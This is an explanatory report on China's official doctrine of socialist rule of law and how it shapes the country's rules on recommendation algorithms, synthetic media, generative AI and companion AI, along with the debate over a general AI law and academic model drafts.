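# China's doctrine of socialist rule of law and its regulation of artificial intelligence

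## What the doctrine says about law and the Party

"Socialist rule of law with Chinese characteristics" (中国特色社会主义法治) is the Chinese Communist Party's official doctrine of law. It covers what law is for, who makes it and who leads the lawmakers. Its first premise is that Party leadership is the basis of the legal order. The Party has built up the doctrine since the 1990s, and since 2020 it has taught the current version as "Xi Jinping Thought on the Rule of Law", after its general secretary. Legislators, judges, ministries and the regulators who write China's rules for artificial intelligence all work under the doctrine.

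### From the 1997 congress to the 2025 conference

In *Provide Sound Legal Guarantees for Socialist Modernization* (2023), the official English text of a November 2020 speech, Xi counts the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, which wrecked the legal system, among the Party's painful lessons. He also recalls that Deng Xiaoping insisted afterwards on strengthening the law.

The doctrine's central phrase is 依法治国 (*yifa zhiguo*), literally "governing the country according to law", and the plainest English for it is "law-based governance". The Party's 15th National Congress adopted the phrase in September 1997, together with the goal of making China "a socialist country ruled by the law", in Beijing Review's (2014) translation. The phrase entered the Constitution in 1999.

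The Central Committee, the Party's senior body between congresses, meets in numbered full sessions called plenums. In October 2014, the Fourth Plenum of the 18th Central Committee became the first in the Party's 93 years to take the rule of law as its theme. It adopted a long Decision containing more than 180 reform measures. The Decision, *中共中央关于全面推进依法治国若干重大问题的决定*, gives the reasons for law-based governance in its opening lines: first the Party's ability to govern, then the people's well-being, then the lasting stability of Party and state.

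The next change was a 2018 amendment to the Constitution. The preamble already affirmed the Party's leadership, and the amendment added to the main text that this leadership is the defining feature of socialism with Chinese characteristics. The Party also set up its first central commission on law-based governance. Xi explained both steps at the commission's opening meeting that August, in *Strengthen the Party's Leadership in the Comprehensive Rule of Law* (2018), and set out ten headings for the doctrine.

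By November 2020 the ten had become eleven, now known as the "eleven upholds", and a central conference gave the whole the name Xi Jinping Thought on the Rule of Law. The eleven commit the Party to uphold:

1. Party leadership over law-based governance
2. a people-centred approach
3. the Chinese socialist path of rule of law
4. governing through the Constitution
5. modernising the state by means of law
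6. a complete system of socialist rule of law
7. joint progress in law-based governance, exercise of power and administration
8. sound lawmaking, strict enforcement, impartial justice and general obedience to law
9. coordination of domestic law with law on foreign-related matters
10. a loyal and competent legal workforce
11. the key role of leading officials

Li Zhanshu, then head of the national legislature, told colleagues that the first three set the political direction and that the others also assign concrete tasks. His speech appears in Fudan University's teaching reader *全面贯彻习近平法治思想 统筹推进法治中国建设* (2021).

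Another central conference met on 17 and 18 November 2025. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges breaking new ground in advancing rule of law in China* (2025), Xi sent an instruction, and Zhao Leji, the current head of the legislature, called Xi's legal thought the guiding philosophy for the long term. Zhao also urged officials to carry out the arrangements of "the fourth plenary session", meaning the Fourth Plenum of the 20th Central Committee, held in October 2025. People searching the literature could confuse this meeting with the earlier Fourth Plenum that adopted the 2014 Decision, because each new Central Committee restarts the numbering.

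### What "rule of law" translates

*Liberal rule of law* is the view that law binds even the highest political power and that independent courts enforce it. Hooper (2022) compares this ideal with Chinese law and divides the ideal into supremacy of law, judicial independence and formal legality. Under *rule by law*, the government uses law as an instrument, but law does not bind those at the top. Critics of the Chinese doctrine classify it as rule by law.

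Official English translations have often rendered 依法治国 as "rule of law". Carl Minzner, a scholar of Chinese law, called this "somewhat misleading" in *After the Fourth Plenum*, published in China Brief. He argued that the term makes most English speakers think of citizens pressing for their rights from below and of legal disputes being judged independently, neither of which was central to what the Party wanted in 2014. He preferred "rule according to law", and thought the nearest English idea was order, in the sense of better governance that is centralised and run from the top.

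Translations still vary. 全面依法治国 appears as "comprehensive law-based governance" in one official speech and "comprehensive rule of law" in another translation. The doctrine's own name uses a different word, 法治 (*fazhi*), which is normally translated as "rule of law". So the translation dispute can't settle what the doctrine permits, and an English reader can't infer independent courts from the words "rule of law" on an official page.

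Xi's historical examples also support Minzner's reading. In 2018 Xi praised the Legalists, an ancient school of statecraft, for advocating 以法而治, "rule by law", and credited their clear and strictly applied laws with making the state of Qin strong enough to unify China. The remark is about ancient China and is not a definition, but most of his examples are of rulers who built powerful states with good legal codes.

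### The five principles of October 2014

The most compact statement of the doctrine is Xi's speech to the plenum on 23 October 2014, officially translated into English as *Uphold Socialist Rule of Law with Chinese Characteristics* (2025). The speech sets out five principles.

Party leadership comes first. The Party is to lead legislation, guarantee enforcement, support the courts and set an example of obedience, and its positions are to guide every stage of legal work. Legal reform must strengthen the Party's position as the governing party, not loosen its hold. Under the procedure set out in the Decision, the legislature sends legislation involving "important" policy to the central Party leaders to "discuss and decide". Minzner observed that power already worked this way in practice. But the Constitution then contained only one general reference to Party control, and liberal scholars could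 accept Party rule as background while questioning the committees through which the Party directs the courts. Putting the procedure in writing made that argument much harder to make.

The second principle is the people's principal position. Law must serve the people, rely on them and protect their rights, and the people take part in running the state "through various channels". Every such channel is under Party leadership, so the principle leaves out political participation that the Party does not lead. There had been more room for such participation earlier. In 2003 Chinese citizens invoked the Constitution to challenge "custody and repatriation", a form of detention, and Party documents of the period mentioned elections and voting in their passages on legal reform. Minzner found such references toned down or gone in 2014. That year Xi called the people's position the fundamental distinction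 between Chinese and capitalist rule of law, but by 2020 he said the biggest difference from the West was Party leadership.

Equality before the law is the principle that constrains officials most. Under it, no organisation or individual may hold a privilege above the Constitution and the law, and no one may override the law "under any pretext". Xi complained of officials who think the country is still "under rule by man" and expect the final say in everything. He told Party organisations and officials never to intervene in the administration of justice, and the Decision provided for records of officials who interfere in court cases, with consequences for their careers and pay. He justified respect for the law on grounds less familiar to a liberal reader, saying that protecting the law's authority protects the "common will" of the Party and the people.

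The fourth principle joins the rule of law to the "rule of virtue" (以德治国). Xi wanted more moral norms turned into law and moral standards backed by the law's compulsory force. Moral education, in turn, should make people willing to obey the law. He tied this principle to the core socialist values, the Party's official list of twelve, and elsewhere in the speech asked for records of how well citizens and organisations comply with the law, with rewards for good faith and punishments for bad. He did not say what the principle forbids, but by implication it rules out a legal order that stays neutral about how people ought to live. This matters a good deal for rules about what a machine may write or recommend.

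Finally, the doctrine requires the rule of law to fit Chinese conditions. Xi granted that the rule of law is an achievement of human civilisation with "universal significance" and that China should learn from other countries, but he rejected "all-out Westernization" and any "complete transplant" of a foreign system. He asked jurists to draw on China's own legal tradition. In 2020 he specified that China should keep out "constitutionalism", "separation of powers" and "judicial independence". This was narrower than the Party's position in the late 1990s, when it already refused multiparty democracy but was open to studying foreign legal models. In 1998 Jiang Zemin and Bill Clinton agreed to cooperate on the rule of law.

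All five remain in the eleven upholds. Party leadership, the people and the Chinese path are now the first three. Equality and virtue have no heading of their own. Equality appears as the ban on privilege, under the heading on the Constitution, and virtue appears under the heading on the system of socialist rule of law.

### Is the Party or the law greater?

The first and third principles are in tension. The Party leads the making of law, but it must also, in Xi's repeated phrase, act within the Constitution and the law. Chinese debate over what happens if the two conflict has a shorthand, 党大还是法大 ("is the Party greater, or the law?").

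Xi answered the question of whether the Party or the law is greater several times in 2015. The official English text of one speech from that February, *Officials Must Set a Good Example in Observing the Law* (2021), contains only the main points, including that Party and law are "highly consistent". The 2020 speech, in which he repeated his answer, gives it more fully. Xi said the question is a "political trap" because China's laws embody the will of the Party and the people, and the Party acts according to those laws. In the official English text he also calls the question "problematic", while the Chinese text in the Fudan University reader uses a blunter term, 伪命题 (false proposition).

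Xi then said that the question is meaningless for the Party "as one integral whole", the body that governs the country, but meaningful for each Party organisation and official, all of whom must obey the law. Party committees may still take up certain matters, but they may not use this to meddle for private ends or to shield wrongdoers. In the Chinese text, their handling of a case should be political, procedural and a matter of duty. Xi insisted that this boundary is clear.

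Xi's distinction between the Party as a whole and its individual organisations and officials is clear when applied to a county Party secretary who telephones a judge about a friend's lawsuit. It is harder to apply to the central leadership. The Party as a whole acts only through particular bodies, such as the Central Committee and its Political Bureau, and these are also Party organisations. If one of them took a decision that broke a statute, the distinction would not settle whether the Party as a whole or one of its organisations had acted. In the first case, Xi holds that asking whether the Party or the law is higher is a false question. In the second, the organisation must obey the law. Xi also does not say who has the standing to decide which case applies. The forms of oversight he listed in 2014 include scrutiny by people's congresses, courts, auditors, the media and the Party itself,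 but he gave none of them final authority over the central leadership. The doctrine also rejects judicial independence, which gives courts that authority in a liberal system.

In a 2014 speech, Xi said that where reform needs something existing law does not allow, the law can be amended first and the reform can follow. Because the Party controls legislation, it has little reason to break a law it can change. Amending the law first does constrain the leadership to some extent, since it must then act through public, general rules. But this constraint holds only as long as the leadership chooses to follow that process, so it does not settle whether the law binds the Party.

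*"Rule of Law" in a Party-State* (Li, 2015) describes the arrangement better than either slogan does, as a "dual normative system" in which the structures of Party and state are integrated. On this view, the Party and the law do not form a single hierarchy with one above the other.

### Which rules outrank which

Three levels of Chinese legal norms below the Constitution matter for AI. Statutes come from the National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee. Administrative regulations come from the State Council, China's cabinet, and rank below statutes. Departmental rules (部门规章) come from ministries and similar bodies and rank below both. These rules are binding, but they may not conflict with national laws, as Li Zhanshu reminded legislators in 2020. China then had 282 statutes and 608 administrative regulations in force.

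The Party can intervene when local regulations conflict with national ones, as it did in Gansu province. Gansu revised its regulations for the Qilian Mountains nature reserve three times, but parts of them still contradicted the national regulations on nature reserves. Xi blamed this laxity, along with weak enforcement, for serious damage to the reserve. He credited the Party's central leadership with dealing with the damage, and a group of Party and government officials faced discipline.

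In the same 2020 speech that restated the Party-and-law answer, Xi listed artificial intelligence among the fields where legislation "still lags behind", and asked for some laws that are short and quick to draft. An outline for building a rule-of-law society followed within weeks. Since then, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has written most of the rules on AI. The CAC issues departmental rules as a state agency, but it is also the office of a Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The same institution therefore serves the Party leaders who set internet policy and writes the binding rules that put that policy into effect.

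## How the doctrine appears in the rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI

The most direct written link between the doctrine and China's AI rules is the outline for building a rule-of-law society that the Central Committee issued in December 2020. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, published parts of it in English as *Implementation Outline for the Construction of a Rule of Law Society (2020-2025)* (2020). The Outline's second section lists its main principles, including Party leadership, equality before the law and combining law with virtue. Section 22 calls for rules on "algorithmic recommendations, deep fakes" and other new technologies. Section 23 extends the rule of virtue to the internet, which officials are to govern by law and improve through virtue.

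China had no dedicated rules on either technology at the time. By August 2023 it had three sets of departmental rules, one each on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (the regulators' term for synthetic media) and generative AI.

### Recommendation algorithms

The CAC, the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator jointly issued the first set of rules, on algorithmic recommendation, on 31 December 2021, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) translates the final text into English. The provisions are based on three statutes, which cover cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and on an older regulation for internet services. They apply to mainland internet services that use algorithms to generate, personalise, rank or filter information, or to make dispatching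 decisions.

One purpose listed in Article 1 is to "carry forward the Socialist core value view". This purpose came last in the August 2021 text, DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), but comes second in the final version, ahead of national security. Article 6 makes it a duty by requiring providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy", which is official shorthand for uplifting content. Under Article 11, they must display such content prominently on front pages, in hot-search lists and in pop-up windows.

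A separate chapter protects users. They can switch off recommendations or choose ones that ignore their personal characteristics, and delete the tags a platform has attached to them. Platforms may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices. Platforms that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest. Every provider must have a working complaints channel.

The penalties don't follow the order of the purposes. A company that breaks the rules on switching off recommendations or on complaints, and refuses to correct the fault, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about $14,000. The articles on mainstream values, prices and workers carry no fine of their own, so regulators must turn to other laws and rules. China has plenty of these for online content, so the values articles can still be enforced. The draft attached a fine to Article 11, but the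 regulators removed it. The lack of a fine for the values articles is odd if one expects the most ideological articles to carry the most explicit punishment.

Users also lost protections between the draft and the final text. The draft banned discriminatory user tags and gave people a right to demand an explanation and a remedy when an algorithm seriously affected their interests. The final version drops the ban and keeps the explanation only as a duty on the provider.

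### Deep synthesis

The CAC and the same two ministries, without the market regulator, signed the second set of rules in November 2022. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023 and have the same legal basis as the first set. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), held in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, cover technology that generates or edits text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. They impose duties on service providers, on the firms that supply them with technology, on users and on app stores.

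Core socialist values again appear among the stated purposes. Article 4 goes further and requires services to "adhere to the correct political direction, public opinion orientation, and values trends". Providers must verify users' real identities, review users' inputs and the service's outputs, and correct false information that people spread with the service. Content that could mislead the public must carry a visible label.

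The main protection for individuals is that anyone who edits another person's face or voice must notify that person and obtain separate consent. The provider only has to prompt the user to do this. Providers must also handle complaints from users and the public. Article 22 sets no fines of its own and refers regulators to existing laws, with heavier penalties when a violation has serious consequences.

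### Generative AI

Seven bodies issued the interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. The development, education, science and broadcasting authorities joined the CAC and the two ministries in issuing them, which helps to explain why the measures contain more about promoting the industry than the earlier rules did. The measures are based on the law on scientific and technological progress as well as the usual three statutes.

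In AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the values clause moves from the purposes in Article 1, where earlier rules had it, to the top of the list of operating requirements in Article 4. There, "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" is followed by a ban on content such as incitement to overturn the socialist system. The same article requires providers to prevent discrimination by race, faith, sex, age and other characteristics, and to respect privacy, reputation and intellectual property. Elsewhere the measures limit the collection of personal information and give users a right to complain to the authorities. Penalties come from the underlying statutes. Where those set no penalty, regulators can't impose fines, but they can warn, criticise, order corrections and finally suspend the service.

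### The five principles set against the articles

| Principle | Closest articles | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Deep synthesis 4; algorithms 6 and 11 | Indirect: no article names the Party |
| The people's principal position | Algorithms 16–22; generative AI 15 and 18 | Partial: people get protection, and their own role is mostly to complain |
| Equality before the law | Algorithms 21; generative AI 4(2) | Weak: the articles restrain companies and leave official privilege alone |
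| Rule of virtue | Algorithms 1, 4, 6 and 8; deep synthesis 1 and 4; generative AI 4 | Strong in all three |
| Chinese conditions | Generative AI 6, on independent innovation | Almost absent: the same article encourages international exchange |

The doctrine's principle of equality is aimed mainly at officials. The AI rules adopt the doctrine's vocabulary of fairness but give officials few duties beyond keeping secrets they learn during inspections.

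The rule of virtue appears much more clearly in the rules. *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a March 2022 commentary from the Cyberspace Administration of China, puts "combining ethics with the rule of law" first among four principles it identifies in the algorithm provisions, citing the ban on algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending. Another of the four, that society should build, govern and share together, comes almost word for word from the Outline's list. The commentary is weak evidence of what the drafters intended, because a commentator can fit official headings to almost any finished text. But it does point to one concrete change from the draft, a requirement in the final provisions that companies set up ethics reviews.

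### A public chatbot and a private one

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must train the model on lawfully sourced data, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and write clear instructions for data labelers. It must also sign service agreements with registered users and set up a complaints portal.

The heavier duties apply only to services with "public-opinion attributes or social-mobilisation capacity", a test that none of the three instruments defines. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) that the first public batch of algorithm filings included apps recommending parenting tips. A general chatbot is therefore unlikely to fall outside the test.

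A service that meets the test needs a security assessment. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* sets requirements for the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. An October 2023 draft standard, which Sheehan describes, quantified these requirements, so engineers could treat the duty to "uphold the core socialist values" largely as a score to reach. Objectionable material had to stay below 4 per cent of each training dataset, and over 90 per cent of answers to sensitive prompts, including those on ideology and politics, had to be acceptable. The draft also regulated how often a model could refuse to answer, so a company could not pass by building a chatbot that refused every political question.

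The company must also complete an algorithm filing. Under the algorithm provisions, this is a registration. The provider submits its details within ten working days of starting the service, and the regulator must accept complete materials within 30 working days. The only ground the provisions give for refusal is incomplete materials. Sheehan found that in 2023 regulators began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which made the registration something close to a licence. This practice changed without a prior change in the text, which suggests that the doctrine's demand for law-based administration does not tightly constrain the CAC.

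If a chatbot writes a passage that incites separatism, Article 14 of the generative AI measures requires the company to promptly stop the output, remove it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service for something illegal, the company must also act against the user, from issuing a warning to closing the account, and keep the records. Inspectors can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms.

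None of these duties apply when a research laboratory uses the same model to write the same passage internally, because Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The laboratory must still follow general statutes on data and security, but not the values clause. The regulators' moral standard therefore applies to what the public can read and hear, not to the technology itself.

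### How the April 2023 draft softened

The final measures were easier for companies than the draft the CAC had published three months earlier, partly because they exempted research. The draft (DigiChina, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023) covered research and development as well as use. Its Article 6 required every provider to submit a security assessment before offering a service to the public. The final measures require an assessment only from services that meet the public-opinion test, and do not require it before launch. Regulators later restored much of the pre-launch check through the way they handled filings.

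The draft also required generated content to be "true and accurate", a standard no language model of the time could meet. The final measures instead require effective steps to improve accuracy. They also omit the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model after a bad output and its fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* described the change as a shift from meeting lofty goals in every case to developing effective measures towards them.

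Some of the softening weakened protections for users. The draft banned providers from profiling users based on what they typed, and the final text dropped that ban.

The final version kept the values clause but changed its wording. The draft required generated content to "reflect" the core socialist values, while the final version requires those who provide or use a service to "uphold" them. This is arguably a more forgiving standard for a machine with unpredictable output. The regulators made concessions on cost, timing and accuracy, but kept the political bans almost intact.

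### Labels in 2025, artificial companions in 2026

Two later instruments test whether the values clause is a reflex that Chinese regulators attach to anything with AI in the title.

AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, contains no such clause. The measures require visible labels on synthetic content that might mislead people, and hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded content and mark each item as synthetic, possibly synthetic or suspected, depending on the evidence. Users can ask for a file without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a log for at least six months. The stated purposes are to promote healthy development, standardise labelling, and protect lawful rights and the public interest.

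The labelling measures are based on the three earlier instruments and cover the same providers, so the values clauses still bind those companies. But the omission suggests that the phrase is not just a formality, because regulators had included it in rules about what content is allowed and left it out of a rule about where content comes from.

The CAC and four other departments issued measures on human-like interactive AI on 10 April 2026. Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that they would take effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, such as artificial companions. They do not cover ordinary customer-service bots or work assistants.

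In the CAC's December 2025 draft, core socialist values appeared in a passage encouraging good applications and in another on training data. The final measures, which the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated into Japanese, keep the training data requirement and also ban services from generating content contrary to these values. The regulators also added fines of up to 100,000 yuan in general and up to 200,000 yuan where someone's life or health has been harmed. Consultation softened the generative AI rules in 2023, whereas the final version of these measures has a narrower scope but tougher sanctions and a stricter values clause than the draft.

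The protections are also the most detailed of any of these rules. A provider may not flatter users into dependence or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. It must remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and notify a guardian or emergency contact when someone shows clear signs of being suicidal. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. Users can copy and delete their chat records, and providers generally need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from those chats.

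These articles are hard to separate into doctrine and consumer protection. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, who compared the draft with laws in New York and California, described the Chinese approach as building values into the design of AI and treating users as vulnerable members of a web of social relationships. On that reading, a ban on designing an AI companion to replace human company is part of the rule of virtue. The ban could also be explained as a response to the harm such products do, and most of the articles would look the same under either explanation.

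### Where the rules came from

Similar wording doesn't show that the doctrine caused the rules. Sheehan traced the first two instruments back from their final texts and concludes that Xi set a general direction, while mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies largely shaped the rules. He rejects the common belief that they began as edicts from the top leaders.

The algorithm provisions began with Toutiao, a news app that ByteDance built around personalised recommendation. In December 2016 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the magazine Caijing that the app should not teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. Within weeks the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, replied that algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary. Over the next sixteen months regulators summoned the company's managers and then had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three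 weeks, and Zhang apologised.

Concern about deepfakes followed in 2019, after a video with one actress's face swapped for another's went viral and a face-swapping app called Zao topped the download charts. That November the CAC and two other bodies issued rules on audiovisual services, and these rules already required labels on some synthetic media. A CAC official warned at the time that deepfakes could create risks to political security. In December the CAC issued broader content rules directing platforms to use recommendation systems to promote "positive" information.

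Other articles have quite different origins. Advisers who worked on the algorithm provisions told Sheehan that the article on gig workers came from the outcry over a 2020 magazine investigation, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". The market regulator probably asked for the ban on monopolistic uses of algorithms when it joined as an issuing body. The term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent, the owner of WeChat, whose research institute promoted it in May 2020 as a less sinister term than "deepfake". One expert whom the CAC consulted cited New York City's public directory of government algorithms as a model, although the doctrine is wary of borrowing from foreign legal systems.

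The evidence for some of these links is stronger than for others. The account of gig work relies on what people who took part have said. Sheehan acknowledges that how Tencent's term reached the drafters is still unknown, and most of the drafting took place in private. Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu support the general account, as they also find that the state, the market and society all influence China's AI rules.

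Sheehan reads section 22 of the 2020 Outline as the result of successful lobbying by the CAC, which had made itself the regulator for both technologies and got them onto the Central Committee's list. The dates fit this reading, because the CAC had regulated parts of both fields a year before the Outline appeared. The Central Committee therefore can't have given the CAC the idea, but it did give the agency a mandate from the top of the Party. The CAC used that mandate, and an article accompanying the deep synthesis rules presented them as an answer to the Central Committee's call.

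However, lobbying from below and ideology from above conflict less than they seem to. Sheehan himself says the core of the Toutiao affair was the Party's insistence on deciding which news people see. Zhang's claim that a platform could be neutral about values contradicted a principle Xi had set out in 2014, so one would expect the values clauses to follow. But one would expect them equally from the Party's much older control of the press, so they are weak evidence for the influence of its legal doctrine in particular.

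The treatment of delivery workers fits that doctrine more closely. In 2021 the state wrote protections for them into several documents, and police arrested a prominent labour organiser. People's interests count under the second principle, but the Party chooses the channels people may use to press for them.

The doctrine probably had its clearest effect on the form of the rules. In 2018 regulators disciplined Toutiao with summonses and a download ban. Since 2022 companies have had published rules to consult and a chance to comment on drafts. Officials are supposed to work this way under law-based governance, which gave the CAC a reason to turn its campaign into law. However, the handling of filings suggests that the doctrine constrained the agency only loosely afterwards.

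## Why China has no general AI law yet, and what the drafts propose

No Chinese statute covers artificial intelligence as a whole. The rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI are only departmental rules. A general AI law has been on and off the State Council's agenda since 2023. Chinese officials and legal scholars present the wait as deliberate.

### Small rules first

The method is known as 小快灵 (*xiao kuai ling*), "small, fast, flexible". A rule of this kind deals with one problem in a few articles and takes little time to draft. Xi used the term in his November 2020 speech, but he also allowed for large statutes in the same passage. Since the doctrine permits both, it does not by itself justify waiting to pass a general AI law.

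The fullest version of that case is *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars that the official newspaper Legal Daily published on 3 July. One of them, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), said that China regulates AI field by field and will write a unified law once conditions and timing are right. He argued that small rules have already solved real problems, such as the misuse of facial recognition, and that industries use AI in such different ways that a law covering them all could end up as empty principles. Meanwhile, he said, court cases, local laws and pilot schemes give national legislators experience to draw on.

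Zhi named three conditions for a general law. Legislators must understand the inherent patterns of AI development. They must know how industry uses AI, because otherwise they can't decide what to regulate or how strictly. They must also know the existing AI rules well and understand how regulators apply them.

These conditions are sensible, but they make a poor test because Zhi gave no threshold for any of them and did not say who decides when they are met. The first may get harder to meet as AI changes. The third should be the easiest, because regulators have run the algorithm filing system since 2022. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which carried excerpts in English, mentions only "the necessary conditions" without listing them.

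Zhi tied these arguments to the doctrine by crediting the Party's centralised leadership for the approach and saying that the choice of legislative path must start from China's national conditions, which is the fifth of Xi's 2014 principles. But his practical arguments would apply equally in a country without that principle. The other scholar, Dai Xin of Peking University, gave the appeal to Chinese conditions more substance by pointing out that regulators could reuse for AI the tools they already had from years of supervising social media, online games and e-commerce.

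Dai also wanted a general law to serve a different purpose, which was to set out the values everyone in the industry must take seriously and which bodies decide which questions by what procedure. Drafting such a law takes much less knowledge of where the technology is going, so legislators could pass it sooner. Dai did not draw this conclusion, but it weakens the argument that they have to wait.

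Other scholars defend the sequence too. Wang and Zhu (2025) favour phased legislation that builds on local experiments and rules for particular sectors. Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, argues that good governance may depend less on "a unified grand design" than on responding to risks as they appear. Zhang helped to write one of the proposed general laws but still describes the small rules as a step towards a general law.

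The dissenters think the small rules have drawbacks. Wang Yi, also of CASS, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that scattered rules with no common purpose leave some risks unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang wants a dedicated AI law now, built around public trust.

Relying on departmental rules also has a drawback, which Zhi partly acknowledges. He wants algorithm filing and security assessment moved from these rules into higher-level law to give them more authority. A 2021 State Council notice generally limits the fines that a departmental rule can create to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where life or health is at stake. The 2026 measures on AI companions have the same ceilings. Regulators who want to impose larger fines must rely on an existing statute or wait for a new one.

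### From the 2023 plan to November 2026

The State Council publishes a plan each year of the bills it intends to draft or send to the legislature. Its 2023 plan listed a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* describes this announcement as quiet. The draft appeared again in the 2024 plan but not in the 2025 plan.

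Legislators instead amended the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI, the first in this national statute, commits the state to supporting basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article mostly describes what the state will do and gives companies few duties that a regulator could enforce, though Zhi calls the new provisions a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI.

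In separate plans published on 11 May 2026, the State Council and the Standing Committee described AI legislation differently. The State Council promised to "accelerate" comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. The Standing Committee only asked the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting, and said it would schedule deliberation as circumstances allowed. The Standing Committee controls its own agenda, so its more cautious wording is probably the better guide to timing. The plans of 2023 and 2024 had included a bill called the "AI Law", but neither of the 2026 passages does.

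Officials have since used firmer language. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, spoke of speeding up *research* on AI legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation and to build the main pillars of a legal system for AI. Wang also said the government would first sum up China's experience of governing AI, which sounds much like Zhi's third condition. But Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reports both remarks, gives no date for a bill.

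Three days later the Standing Committee ended a session without passing a general AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the committee adopted laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and the Antarctic, and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

### Cities and courts in the meantime

Local legislatures have moved faster. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed laws to promote the AI industry in 2022, and more local laws followed in 2026. On 11 November, Cailian Press (2026) reported that Suzhou had issued the first local AI regulation in Jiangsu province. A month earlier, *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state news weekly 瞭望 (Outlook), described the new local laws as a way to work out an approach to national legislation.

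Some of the local drafts go further than the national rules. The Jiangsu provincial draft would make AI providers explain an algorithmic decision, on request and in plain terms, when it affects people's interests in areas such as health, finance, justice or public administration. The CAC dropped a similar right from its algorithm rules in 2021. Hangzhou's draft would require disclosure of the basic logic and main parameters of algorithms that assist public decisions, and a full record of how each decision was made. This puts a duty on the state, which the national AI rules almost never do. The Hangzhou draft is also meant to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for abusive layoffs.

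Local laws can't do everything, however. The experts whom 瞭望 interviewed said that liability, citizens' rights and governance across regions need national legislation.

The Supreme People's Court has provided interim guidance on liability in its opinions of 7 September 2026, which tell judges how to apply existing law to AI disputes. Sun Haoliang explains in *规则转译* (2026) that a person or company is liable only if at fault, unless a statute expressly provides otherwise. Judges decide fault from factors such as how autonomous the system was, how transparent it was and whether anyone could technically have prevented the harm. Self-driving cars and other physical products fall under product liability. Sun says the approach is meant to keep heavy liability from discouraging innovation.

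### Three drafts, none of them official

In a 2024 symposium, *人工智能法*, Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues debated whether an AI law was necessary and feasible. The journal's editors wrote that most scholars by then wanted faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules. Three groups of academics have published complete drafts without waiting for the government.

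A CASS team released its model law in August 2023, and DigiChina translated it into English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The team has since revised it, and Zhou, Cao and colleagues published the June 2025 version as *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*. A group including Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun wrote the Scholars' Draft of March 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*.

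The newest draft is from Zhejiang University, which launched version 1.0 on 24 September 2026. Red Star News, in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), reports that the team cut the draft from 174 articles to 99 over about six months. The team visited more than 20 companies, consulted ministries and worked on Hangzhou's local legislation at the same time.

| | CASS model law | Scholars' Draft | Zhejiang 1.0 |
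|---|---|---|---|
| Main idea | Balance development and security | Promote innovation, with extra control of "critical AI" | Match a system's abilities to its task |
| Control before use | Permits for activities on a "negative list", plus a registry | Stricter supervision of critical AI | Assessment of fit; outright bans on some uses |
| Individuals | End-user rights and protection for whistleblowers | A chapter on users' rights | Specific provisions on users' rights |
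| The state | Check whether laws and policies suit AI | Principles cover public-sector use | Courts and law enforcement presumed high-impact |
| Liability | A "safe harbour" for generative AI | Separate rules for developers, providers and users | Depends partly on fit |

Of the drafts, the CASS proposal would most change who regulates AI. *Analyzing an expert proposal for China's artificial intelligence law* (Webster, 2023) explains that it would create a National AI Office to keep responsibility from fragmenting. The concern is real, since seven bodies signed the generative AI measures. But the new office would presumably take power from the CAC and other ministries, which have little reason to welcome it.

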